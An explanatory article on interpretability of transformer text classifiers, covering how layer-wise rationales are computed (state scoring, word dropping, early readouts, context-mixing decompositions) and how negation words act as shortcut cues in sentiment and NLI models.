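# Layer-by-layer rationales in text classifiers: early shortcut cues and whether later layers correct them

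## Text encoders, rationales and shortcut cues

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Many classifiers use an encoder, a transformer neural network that processes the whole text at once and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word fragment. Each of the encoder's stacked layers revises the vectors from the layer below, and the classifier uses the top layer's output to choose a label. To explain a label, researchers usually look for the words that contributed most to it, and they can do this at any layer as well as at the output. The results sometimes differ between layers. For example, a word that supports the wrong label in a lower layer may support a different label, or none, in a higher one.

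### From a review to a label

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder that most of this research uses. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has twelve layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it very small by 2026 standards.

BERT's tokenizer splits text, such as the invented review "Not a dull moment.", into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, but the tokenizer splits a rarer word such as "flightless" into "flight" and "less". It also adds a special token, [CLS], before the text and a separator after it, so the review becomes seven tokens, including the full stop. For each token, BERT adds three vectors of 768 numbers: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair. The sum is the token's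 embedding. It doesn't yet include any context, so "Not" has the same embedding at the start of this review as at the start of a negative one.

Context comes in through the layers. Each has a self-attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on every position separately. In self-attention the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight with which position i draws on position j is then

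$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Position i receives the weighted sum of all the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. BERT-base has twelve such mechanisms, or heads, side by side in each layer, each with d = 64. The feed-forward part expands every vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result to 768 again. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in, and then rescale, so traces of the original word can survive a long way up.

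A token's hidden state is the vector that a layer outputs at that token's position. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so after a single layer the hidden state of "dull" can already carry information about a "not" two places before it, and the hidden state of "not" can carry information about "dull". In GPT-style models, a token attends only to itself and the tokens to its left.

The [CLS] token doesn't represent a word, but it takes part in attention like the other tokens. The classifier uses only this token's hidden state after the twelfth layer, C. A classification layer multiplies C by a matrix W, which has one row of 768 weights per label, and turns the results into probabilities, softmax(CWᵀ). For the sample review, a good model might give 0.97 to "favourable". The hidden states of the first eleven layers affect the label only through the layers above them. To get a prediction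 from one of these earlier layers, a researcher has to construct a readout, which is a prediction taken from an intermediate layer as if the model stopped there.

BERT's training has two stages. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues hid a share of the words in a collection of books and Wikipedia articles totalling 3.3 billion words, and trained the model to restore them from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another. The second stage, fine-tuning, needs labelled examples. The developer adds the classification layer, which has 1,536 weights for two labels, runs the model on small batches of reviews, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct labels. These adjustments reach all 110 million parameters, so fine-tuning can alter what every layer computes. Before fine-tuning, even the last [CLS] state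 does not meaningfully summarize a sentence.

The reviews in many of these experiments come from SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) parsed 11,855 sentences from film reviews into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase from very negative to very positive. The two-label version leaves out neutral sentences and keeps 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. Because phrases are rated too, the dataset shows how far a phrase's sentiment can differ from that of the whole sentence. For example, "slow and repetitive parts" appears in a sentence rated positive overall, since the film also has "just enough spice to keep it interesting". The best model of 2013 labelled 85.4% of the test sentences correctly. BERT-base reached 93.5% in 2018,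 after fine-tuning on about 67,000 sentences and phrases.

### Plausible and faithful rationales

An attribution is a score for each token that measures how much the token contributed to an output. Some methods compute how sharply the output responds to a small change in the token's vector, while others delete or replace words and run the model again. A rationale is the set of input words that an explanation presents as the basis of the prediction, often the tokens with the highest attributions. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) required a rationale to be short and to produce, on its own, nearly the same prediction as the full text. Its example is a beer review that opens with two negations (the beer "was n't what i expected", and the writer is "not sure" about its style) and then gives five stars for looks. The rationale for the stars is "a very pleasant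 ruby red-amber color". A layer-wise rationale is computed from the hidden states of one chosen layer, and researchers have used several methods whose results mean different things.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible when it convinces people and faithful when it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a classifier might correctly label a biography beginning "Ms. X practices medicine" as "physician" rather than "surgeon", but partly because of "Ms.", since most surgeons in its training data were men. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed three readers the output of several such classifiers, all about 96% accurate. With the original highlights, the readers suspected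 an influence of gender in 66% of cases. When the highlights were on professional words such as "medicine", they suspected it in none, although those classifiers also relied on gender. Three readers is a small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from any test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by eye whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The alternative is to treat a highlighted text as a claim about the model and test it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two measurements. Comprehensiveness is the probability of the predicted label on the full text minus its probability on the text without the rationale. Sufficiency is the probability on the full text minus the probability on the rationale alone. If removing "not" and "dull" from the sample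 review lowers the probability of "favourable" from 0.97 to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.57, which counts in favour of the rationale. But the remaining text, "a moment", is hardly a review, and some of the drop may come from the oddness of the input.

A second difficulty, which matters a good deal for negation, is that scores for single tokens rest on the assumption that each part of the text contributes independently. In "not a dull moment", neither "not" nor "dull" does. The field has not settled on a remedy. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the tests in use rely on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may hold for one task or kind of input and fail for another.

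### Shortcut cues

Gender in the biographies is a shortcut cue, a word or pattern that correlates with a label in the training data but does not justify it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. Most of its examples involve images. One network recognised cows as long as they stood on grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

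Training rewards such cues because the loss, the quantity that training reduces, depends on the label but not on the reason for it. Suppose that "not" occurs in 100 training reviews and that 80 of them are unfavourable. With no other information about these reviews, a model gets its lowest loss by giving "unfavourable" a probability of 0.8 whenever the word appears. This rule needs only the embedding of "not", whereas reading "not a dull moment" correctly takes at least one round of attention to combine "not" and "dull". Only the 20 favourable reviews push the model towards a better rule. A test set from the same source will not expose the problem, because the cue works just as often there.

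A model can also take a shortcut by ignoring a word. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) had BERT-base decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "the children are holding flowers" implies "the children are holding plants", but when both sentences contain "not", the second implies the first. The model's fine-tuning data contained only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences. It was right on 94.4% of the test pairs without "not" and 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model must have applied the rule for sentences without "not" almost every time. Further fine-tuning on negated pairs raised the 2.2% to 90%, on words the model had not seen under negation, and barely reduced performance on the original task. BERT-base could therefore learn the correct rule,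 but its original fine-tuning data had provided little training signal for it.

### Probes and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a finished model to test what information they contain. The simplest kind computes $\hat{z} = g(Wh_\ell + b)$, where $h_\ell$ is a hidden state at layer ℓ and z is some property of the text. Training changes only W and b, not the encoder. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that predicts each word's part of speech from the hidden states of a sentiment model. High accuracy is evidence that the information is present, provided the probe has not merely memorised its training words. One control for this is to train the probe on random labels and check that it does much worse. High accuracy does not show that the model uses the information, because a hidden state can hold leftovers of earlier processing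 that no later computation uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured this gap in BERT-base. A probe on the last hidden states could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they erased from those states everything a linear probe could use to tell this, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The last hidden states contained the information, but BERT did not rely on it from that point on to predict words, though earlier layers may have used it already. By contrast, erasing information about broad parts of speech cut accuracy to 62%, while erasing an equal number of random directions left it at 90%. Such results depend on how cleanly the erasure works. In one test in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with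 Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), the 2020 method reduced accuracy at predicting masked words from 57% to 9% even when it removed random directions, while two newer methods left it above 56%.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses an internal activation, by replacing it with one from another input and observing the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a GPT-style model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the difference between the two sentences. Researchers usually repeat the patch across layers, positions and pairs of inputs, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes.

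The same procedure would work on an encoder with the reviews "Not a dull moment." and "Such a dull moment.", which have the same number of tokens. Copying the hidden state of "not" at layer 3 into the run on the unfavourable review tests whether that state is sufficient to make the label favourable. Copying the layer 3 state of "such" into the run on the favourable review tests whether the original state was necessary. The two results can differ because, where two components are each sufficient, knocking out one may change little, and some models contain backup components that make up for much of the loss. Patching also finds only differences between the two chosen inputs, so it misses parts of the model that treat "not" and "such" alike. Geiger and colleagues intervened in this way on BERT after the further fine-tuning on negated pairs. On large parts of their test set, the outputs changed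 as expected if the model first computes the relation between the two swapped words and then reverses it under "not".

When a misleading word stands out at an early layer, has the model made a mistake there, and does the mistake last? Suppose a layer-wise rationale for "Not a dull moment." highlights "not" at layer 2. If "not" pushes the label readable at that layer towards "unfavourable" but no longer pushes the final prediction that way, it is a corrected cue. If it still pushes the final prediction that way, it is a kept cue. It may also be neither, because the correct answer depends on "not" too. Without it, "a dull moment" is a complaint.

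## Three things a layer's rationale can mean

Layer-wise rationales come from at least three different computations, so a highlight on "not" at layer 2 does not show whether later layers correct that cue or keep it. State scoring measures how much each hidden state at the layer affects the model's final output. Word dropping uses only the hidden states up to that layer to look for input words that could be removed without changing the final output. An early readout takes a prediction at the layer itself, which the researcher then attributes to the input words. The results are easy to confuse because each computation produces a sentence with highlighted words and a layer number. Only the early readout gives the label that the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer.

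### State scoring and integrated gradients

The part of a fine-tuned encoder above layer ℓ is a function, F_ℓ, that takes the hidden states of layer ℓ and returns the final probability of a label. State scoring treats these hidden states as the input and divides the credit for the output among them.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a hidden state changes slightly. It can miss a contribution entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 rather than 0 only because of x. Similarly, when a classifier already gives a label a probability of 99%, small changes to a hidden state barely move that probability.

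Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along a straight path from a baseline (an input that stands for the absence of information) to the real input. At layer ℓ, the score of position i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_\ell(i) = (h_i - h'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_\ell\big(h' + \alpha(h-h')\big)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha$$

where h is the full set of hidden states, h′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real states. The dot product combines the 768 dimensions of a state into one number. In the example with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For a real network, the computer replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the path.

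The scores of all positions add up to F_ℓ(h) − F_ℓ(h′), a property known as completeness. For example, if the probability of "favourable" is 0.97 for a review and 0.50 for the baseline, the scores add up to 0.47. A state's score is positive if it raises the probability and negative if it lowers it.

Even with completeness, the researcher still has to choose a path and a baseline. Several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each fixes the path in advance. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a vector of zeros in place of the word embedding as the baseline. This is harder to defend at a hidden layer, since BERT rescales its states after every layer and the upper layers hardly ever receive a state of all zeros.

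Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with identical outputs get identical scores. Integrated gradients meet this requirement for input words but may not for hidden states, because one network may combine "not" and "dull" by layer 3 while another with the same outputs does so at layer 9. A layer-wise score therefore depends on how a particular network divides its computation across layers, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out.

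Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, applied the method to each layer of a BERT-base model that finds the answer to a question in a passage. They used an all-zero baseline and took 50 points on the path. For each passage word, they computed the length of its vector of scores, then rescaled these lengths to add up to 1. A length is never negative, so their rationales show how strongly a word's state affects the answer but not in which direction. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) scores the states of one layer in another way, using information bottlenecks that limit how much of each hidden state passes to the layers above.

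State scoring has a structural problem in the top layers of a BERT classifier. The classification layer uses only the last [CLS] state, so every other position at layer 12 has an effect of exactly zero. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reports attributions for the first BERT layer only, because importance tends to concentrate on [CLS] in later layers. A question-answering model like that of Ramnath and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it uses the last hidden states of all the passage words to choose where the answer starts and ends.

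### Word dropping

Word dropping also concerns the final output, but it returns input words instead of scores for hidden states. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to drop as many words as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same. The network uses the hidden states up to layer ℓ to select the words. They replaced the dropped words with a learned neutral vector and ran the altered text through the whole model.

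If the small network can drop a word from layer 3 onwards but not before, the states up to layer 3 contain enough information to tell that the final output does not need the word. This doesn't show which label the classifier would predict at layer 3, because every run goes through all the layers. It also doesn't show the direction of a word's effect, because a word stays in the rationale if the output needs it, whether it supports the label directly or reverses the meaning of its neighbour.

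### Early readouts

The usual way to build a readout for an encoder is to train a small classifier, or head, on each layer, as *DecoderLens* (2023) notes. In *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018), Kaya, Hong and Dumitras compared two ways of training such heads on image classifiers. They either froze the original network and trained only the heads, which left its final predictions unchanged, or trained the network and heads together. One of their networks classified 58.6% of test images correctly. Its best inner head reached 59.3% on the frozen network and 63.1% after joint training. Joint training improved the heads but also changed the layers below them, so it can't be used to explain an existing model.

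Even when the network is frozen, a head trained on the correct labels can, like any probe, use information that later layers never use. A powerful head can also do part of the computation itself, so its prediction appears at an earlier layer than the model's own would.

The logit lens avoids training by applying the model's own output layer early. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, for GPT-style models that predict the next token. Each layer k of such a model adds an update u_k to a running vector, and at the end the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U. The logit lens leaves out the updates of all the layers above ℓ:

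$$\text{full model: } \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} u_k\Big]W_U \qquad\quad \text{logit lens: } \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 is given a text that ends in "GPT-3, an aut". An early layer yields "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and later layers converge on the correct "oregressive". *PatchLens* points out that information later layers rely on may not appear among the top predictions.

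For some models the results make little sense. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in two GPT-style models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. In a third, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words. At most of the layers, its average word probabilities diverged from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model in the Pythia family diverged by only 0.0068 bits.

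Layers can represent the same information in different ways, so an output matrix that fits the last layer may misread an early one. The tuned lens corrects for this. Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix A and a vector b for each layer so that the logit lens, applied to Ah_ℓ + b, came as close as possible to the model's final output. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct answer, training doesn't reward the correction for doing the task better than the model did. The same target may be a drawback for studying early mistakes, because the correction learns to predict the final answer wherever the early states allow it, and may hide a mistake that a simpler readout would show.

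*SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a more recent method for GPT-style models that also needs no training. It keeps only the start token and the last token of the prompt and passes their hidden states through the remaining layers. On several models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, its accuracy at the best layer ranged from 1.1 percentage points below the logit lens's to 0.7 points above. Because the later layers process these hidden states, the prediction depends on them as well as on layer ℓ.

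Neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens suits BERT particularly well. Belrose and colleagues point out that both are meant mainly for models that normalise a vector before each update, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) considers only such models. BERT normalises after each update, so its last hidden state is not a simple running sum. A researcher can still feed an early [CLS] state into BERT's classification layer, as *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) does with the equivalent parts of an image classifier. But if the result at layer 3 is "unfavourable", either the state at layer 3 already favours that label or the result is an error caused by applying weights fitted to layer 12. Training a separate head on layer 3 reduces the second risk but makes it unclear again how much the head has learned by itself.

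After taking the readout, the researcher attributes it to the text, for instance by deleting a word and taking the readout again. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, used gradients instead. They averaged BERT's hidden states at a layer, trained a classifier on the average to detect some property of the sentence, and multiplied the gradient of the classifier's output by each position's hidden state. These scores explain a prediction made at the layer, but in terms of its hidden states rather than the input words.

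### A worked example: "not bad"

A constructed two-layer model, far simpler than BERT, makes the differences exact. It gives "not" a fixed score of −1, "bad" a score of −2 and every other word a score of 0. Layer 1 stores each word's score in a separate state, and a readout at that layer adds the scores. Layer 2 also adds the scores, plus 5 if "not" and "bad" occur together. A total below zero means "unfavourable" and one above zero means "favourable". For the review "not bad", the readout at layer 1 is −3, which is wrong, and the final score is +2, which is right.

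Here, the effect of a word is the score with it minus the score without it. Without "not", the readout at layer 1 would be −2, so "not" has an effect of −1 on that readout. State scoring removes the layer 1 state of "not" and runs layer 2 on what remains. The bonus for the pair disappears and the final score is −2, so the state has an effect of 2 − (−2) = +4. "Not" at layer 1 therefore pushes towards "unfavourable" by the early readout but towards "favourable" by state scoring, because state scoring includes what layer 2 does with the word. Word dropping keeps both "not" and "bad" in the rationale, since removing either changes the final label.

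A model whose second layer has no rule for pairs misclassifies "could not look away", which is praise. Only "not" has a score, so the total is −1 at both layers and the model labels the review unfavourable.

| | Readout at layer 1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | −3 | +2 |
| the same without "not" | −2 | −2 |
| effect of "not" | **−1** | **+4** |
| "could not look away" (no pair rule) | −1 | −1 |
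| the same without "not" | 0 | 0 |
| effect of "not" | **−1** | **−1** |

The word "not" is therefore a corrected cue in "not bad" and a kept cue in "could not look away". A heatmap that shows only the size of the effect would highlight "not" at both layers in both reviews, and more strongly at the output of the model that corrected it. So a highlight that persists through the layers is not evidence of a kept cue. To tell a corrected cue from a kept one, a researcher needs the direction of the word's effect on both an early readout and the final output.

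The example also shows why two forms of state scoring can give scores of different sizes. Removing "not" lowers the final score by 4 points, and removing "bad" lowers it by 3. These drops add up to 7, more than the final score of 2, because each removal takes away the whole 5-point bonus for the pair. Integrated gradients divide the bonus instead. If a and b scale the layer 1 states of "not" and "bad" from 0 to 1, the final score is −a − 2b + 5ab. Along the straight path from zero, the gradient for a is −1 + 5α, which averages 1.5, and the gradient for b is −2 + 5α, which averages 0.5. These scores add up to 2, as completeness requires. The method gives half the bonus to each word by convention, so the equal split is not a finding about the model.

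Finally, the early label depends on the readout. A linear head at layer 1 gives each word a fixed weight. It cannot label "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" all correctly, because "not" would need a positive weight next to "bad" and a negative one next to "good". A head with its own nonlinear layer could learn how "not" changes the meaning of each word. It would then label "not bad" correctly at layer 1, and we would not see the early mistake, even though the model itself combines the two words only at layer 2.

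### From positions back to words

In the constructed model, the state at the position of "not" contains only "not". In BERT, this is true only of the embeddings, because attention mixes information across positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in pre-trained BERT-base on 408 examples (21,723 tokens). They computed how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each input token, then scaled the responses so that they summed to 100% for each state. The token at the state's own position had a median share of 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. It was always the largest contributor up to layer 3, but in the last two layers another token contributed more in 30% of cases.

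Brunner and colleagues could still identify 93% of the tokens from their last hidden states, using a learned linear map. But a state that reveals which word it started from can consist mostly of context.

It is therefore hard to tell from highlights at deep layers which words matter. If a researcher deletes the layer 6 state at "not", the state at "bad" still holds whatever it picked up from "not" in the first six layers. The deletion may therefore have little effect even when the final label depends heavily on "not". A state can also contribute heavily when its token is uninformative in itself. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a readout to estimate the number of words in a sentence, and in the higher layers the states of the full stop and the separator token contributed most. The full stop as a word carries no information about length, but its hidden state keeps information about its position,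 which at the end of a sentence is nearly the same as the sentence's length.

One way to get from states back to words is to trace the mixing layer by layer. Attention weights alone are not enough for this, because they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply and the part of each state that bypasses attention. They are also not unique. Brunner and colleagues proved that for texts longer than 64 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output from a BERT-base attention head. More recent methods therefore use the vectors themselves to measure contributions. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), for instance, proposes a score for the mixing in each encoder layer that accounts for the whole layer, not just its attention weights.

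ALTI, by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, starts from the fact that the output of an attention block is a sum of vectors, one from each position, plus constants. The closer one of these vectors lies to the sum, the larger its contribution. For layer ℓ this gives a table C^ℓ, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of position j in the new state at position i. Multiplying the tables traces the states back to the input words:

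$$R^\ell = C^\ell \, C^{\ell-1} \cdots C^1$$

Suppose that after layer 1 the state at "bad" is 30% "not" and 70% "bad", the state at "not" is 80% "not" and 20% "bad", and [CLS] is unchanged. If layer 2 builds its [CLS] state from 60% of the state at "bad", 20% of the state at "not" and 20% of the old [CLS], the word "not" contributes 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34 of the new state, slightly more than half of it through the position of "bad".

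In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) apply the same multiplication to different tables. They measure each contribution by the length of its vector and include both normalisation steps of each layer. To check the resulting word ranking, they compared it with one from gradients. On the film reviews of SST, GlobEnc's ranking had an average correlation of 0.77 with the gradient ranking, compared with −0.11 for raw attention weights. When they included only one of the two normalisation steps, the correlation fell to −0.21, apparently because the two partly cancel out. With both steps, the correlation had already reached 0.74 by layer 6, which suggests that the ranking changes little after the middle of the model. But they note that the final decision may still change. In the "not bad" example, too, both words matter at both layers while the label flips.

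ALTI and GlobEnc reduce every contribution to a single positive number, which shows how much of a word reached a state but not whether it pushed the label up or down. They also leave out the classification layer and, for the most part, the feed-forward parts of the layers. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps whole vectors instead. It writes each hidden state as a sum of one vector per input word, $x_i^\ell = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^\ell$, and passes each vector through every part of the model separately. It has to approximate how the nonlinear function in the feed-forward part acts on each word's vector. If the function turns 2 into 1.5, DecompX multiplies each word's share of the 2 by 0.75, so the shares still add up to the true result. At the end, the classification layer turns the vectors into one positive or negative score per word and label, and the scores for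 a label sum to the model's score for that label.

The DecompX paper compares the methods by masking the words that each ranked highest and averaging the results over different amounts of masking. On SST, a fine-tuned BERT-base's accuracy fell to 67.1% with GlobEnc's ranking, 64.5% with integrated gradients, 57.7% with ALTI and 40.8% with DecompX. Lower accuracy means the method found words the model needed more. These results support DecompX as an explanation of the final label, though masking also produces unnatural text. They don't test its account of the intermediate layers.

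The decomposition can in principle explain an early readout as well. If the readout at layer ℓ is linear, its score splits exactly into one signed part per input word, and a researcher could compare the part for "not" with its part in the final score. The comparison would still miss a word's influence on the attention weights, because DecompX takes those weights as given. If "not" works mainly by changing how strongly [CLS] attends to "bad", DecompX gives most of the credit to "bad", although deleting "not" would reverse the label.

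## Negation words as misleading cues

A sentiment classifier that treats every "not", "no" and "never" as a sign of an unfavourable review will be right more often than wrong, because people use more negation when they complain. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, counted negation words in English reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, consumer products and scientific papers. In every dataset, sentences in negative reviews contained more negation words than sentences in positive reviews, and almost twice as many in the reviews of restaurants, hotels and papers. If the ratio were exactly two to one and both kinds of review had the same number of sentences, two thirds of all negations would come from negative reviews.

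Aithal and Tan fine-tuned BERT on whole reviews, where it reached 94% to 98% accuracy, and then applied it to single sentences to find out what opinion those with a negation express. In negative reviews, it labelled 88.6% of the sentences with a negation as negative, compared with 73.1% of all sentences. In positive reviews, it labelled only 44.7% of the sentences with a negation as negative. These figures exclude SST and the paper reviews. BERT may also use "not" as a shortcut itself, so the true shares could be lower.

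Only 14.2% of negations in negative reviews, and 9.7% in positive ones, stand directly before an opinion word (one that is positive or negative). Many of the rest are in sentences like "I will not return", which contain no opinion word. When an opinion word does follow a negation in a negative review, it is more often positive than negative (about 20 times as often in the paper reviews). A training set of reviews therefore contains more phrases like "not great", where counting "not" as unfavourable gives the right label, than phrases like "not bad", where it gives the wrong one.

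Models also do badly on the rarer pattern when detecting duplicate questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) presents *CheckList*, a set of behavioural tests. In one test, the second question in each pair replaces a word in the first with its negated opposite, such as "positive" with "not negative", and the model should recognise the two as duplicates. BERT-base failed on 81.6% of these pairs, and RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture and more pre-training, failed on 88.6%. Guessing would fail on half. The test can't separate the effect of "not" from that of the opposite word, since "negative" alone would also make the questions look different.

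A negation cue can also be part of a word. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found that large language models treat "uninteresting" as a stronger sign of negative sentiment than "not interesting". A rationale that includes only separate negation words would miss the prefix "un-".

### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a model assigns one of three labels to a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, "contradiction" that it can't be, and "neutral" that it might be. Geiger and colleagues tested BERT on this task with the sentences about children holding flowers.

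Much of the training data comes from SNLI and MultiNLI, two collections for which crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is often to negate something. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well such habits predict the label. They trained a simple classifier on single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypotheses, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%. Nobody can tell from a hypothesis alone whether an unseen premise contradicts it, so the classifier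 must have relied on cues in the wording.

To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word w and label c:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The value is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as chance predicts. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 80% of those with "nobody" are, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.33 = 2.4 and the logarithm is positive. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. So were some words without negation, such as "sleeping", which contradicts every activity in a premise. Even the strongest indicators are not very frequent, so negation accounts for only part of the 67%.

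*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports data in which every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". A model can learn to predict "contradiction" from the phrase alone. It would then mislabel the pair "The beach is deserted" and "Nobody is on the beach", where the premise entails the hypothesis.

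MultiNLI contains few counterexamples. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a training set of 206,175 examples, of which only 1,521 (0.7%) were entailments with one of the four negation words above. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral examples with a negation word, which a model would misclassify if it treated the word as a sign of contradiction.

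The link between negation and contradiction depends on who writes the sentences. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most indicative of contradiction were all negations in the part written by lay people, but only one of the top three was a negation in the part written by experts.

Gururangan and colleagues also split the test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Training only on hard examples might not help, because the labels are correct and the problem is their distribution. For example, if a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

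### When a model ignores "not"

BERT can also give "not" too little weight, as in the tests by Geiger and colleagues. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested pre-trained BERT on simple statements with the last word missing. For statements such as "A robin is a ...", both BERT-base and BERT-large always gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one. For statements such as "A robin is not a ...", they gave the false completion the higher probability every time.

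A later test, *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024), gives the model more context. The text first mentions a person who likes some activity, then continues with a sentence such as "She isn't happy to ...". A model that processes the negation should name the activity less often. BERT-base barely did so, and "very happy" reduced the repetitions more than "isn't happy" did. RoBERTa-large came closest to the expected behaviour, with drops of more than 50% and only small drops in the control sentences.

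Both tests concern word prediction before fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned classifier may behave differently. Still, they are a reason not to treat a missing highlight on "not" as a good sign. A classifier that ignores "not" would mislabel "not a dull moment" because of "dull", and a faithful rationale would not highlight "not".

### Two routes in GPT-style models

The most detailed causal account of negation comes from GPT-style models rather than encoders. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied six models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, all without instruction training. They wrote 162 questions in four forms each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models should prefer "frog" to "dog" after the first prompt and the reverse after the second.

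The models were right 92% to 97% of the time on prompts without negation. With "not", accuracy fell to between 45% and 58%, which looks like guessing. To check this, Zhou and colleagues measured whether "not" moved the scores in the right direction, even if it didn't change the answer. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points without "not" and by 1 point with it, the second answer is still wrong, but "not" has shifted the balance by 5 points towards "dog". In every model, the shift went the right way for more than 95% of the prompt pairs.

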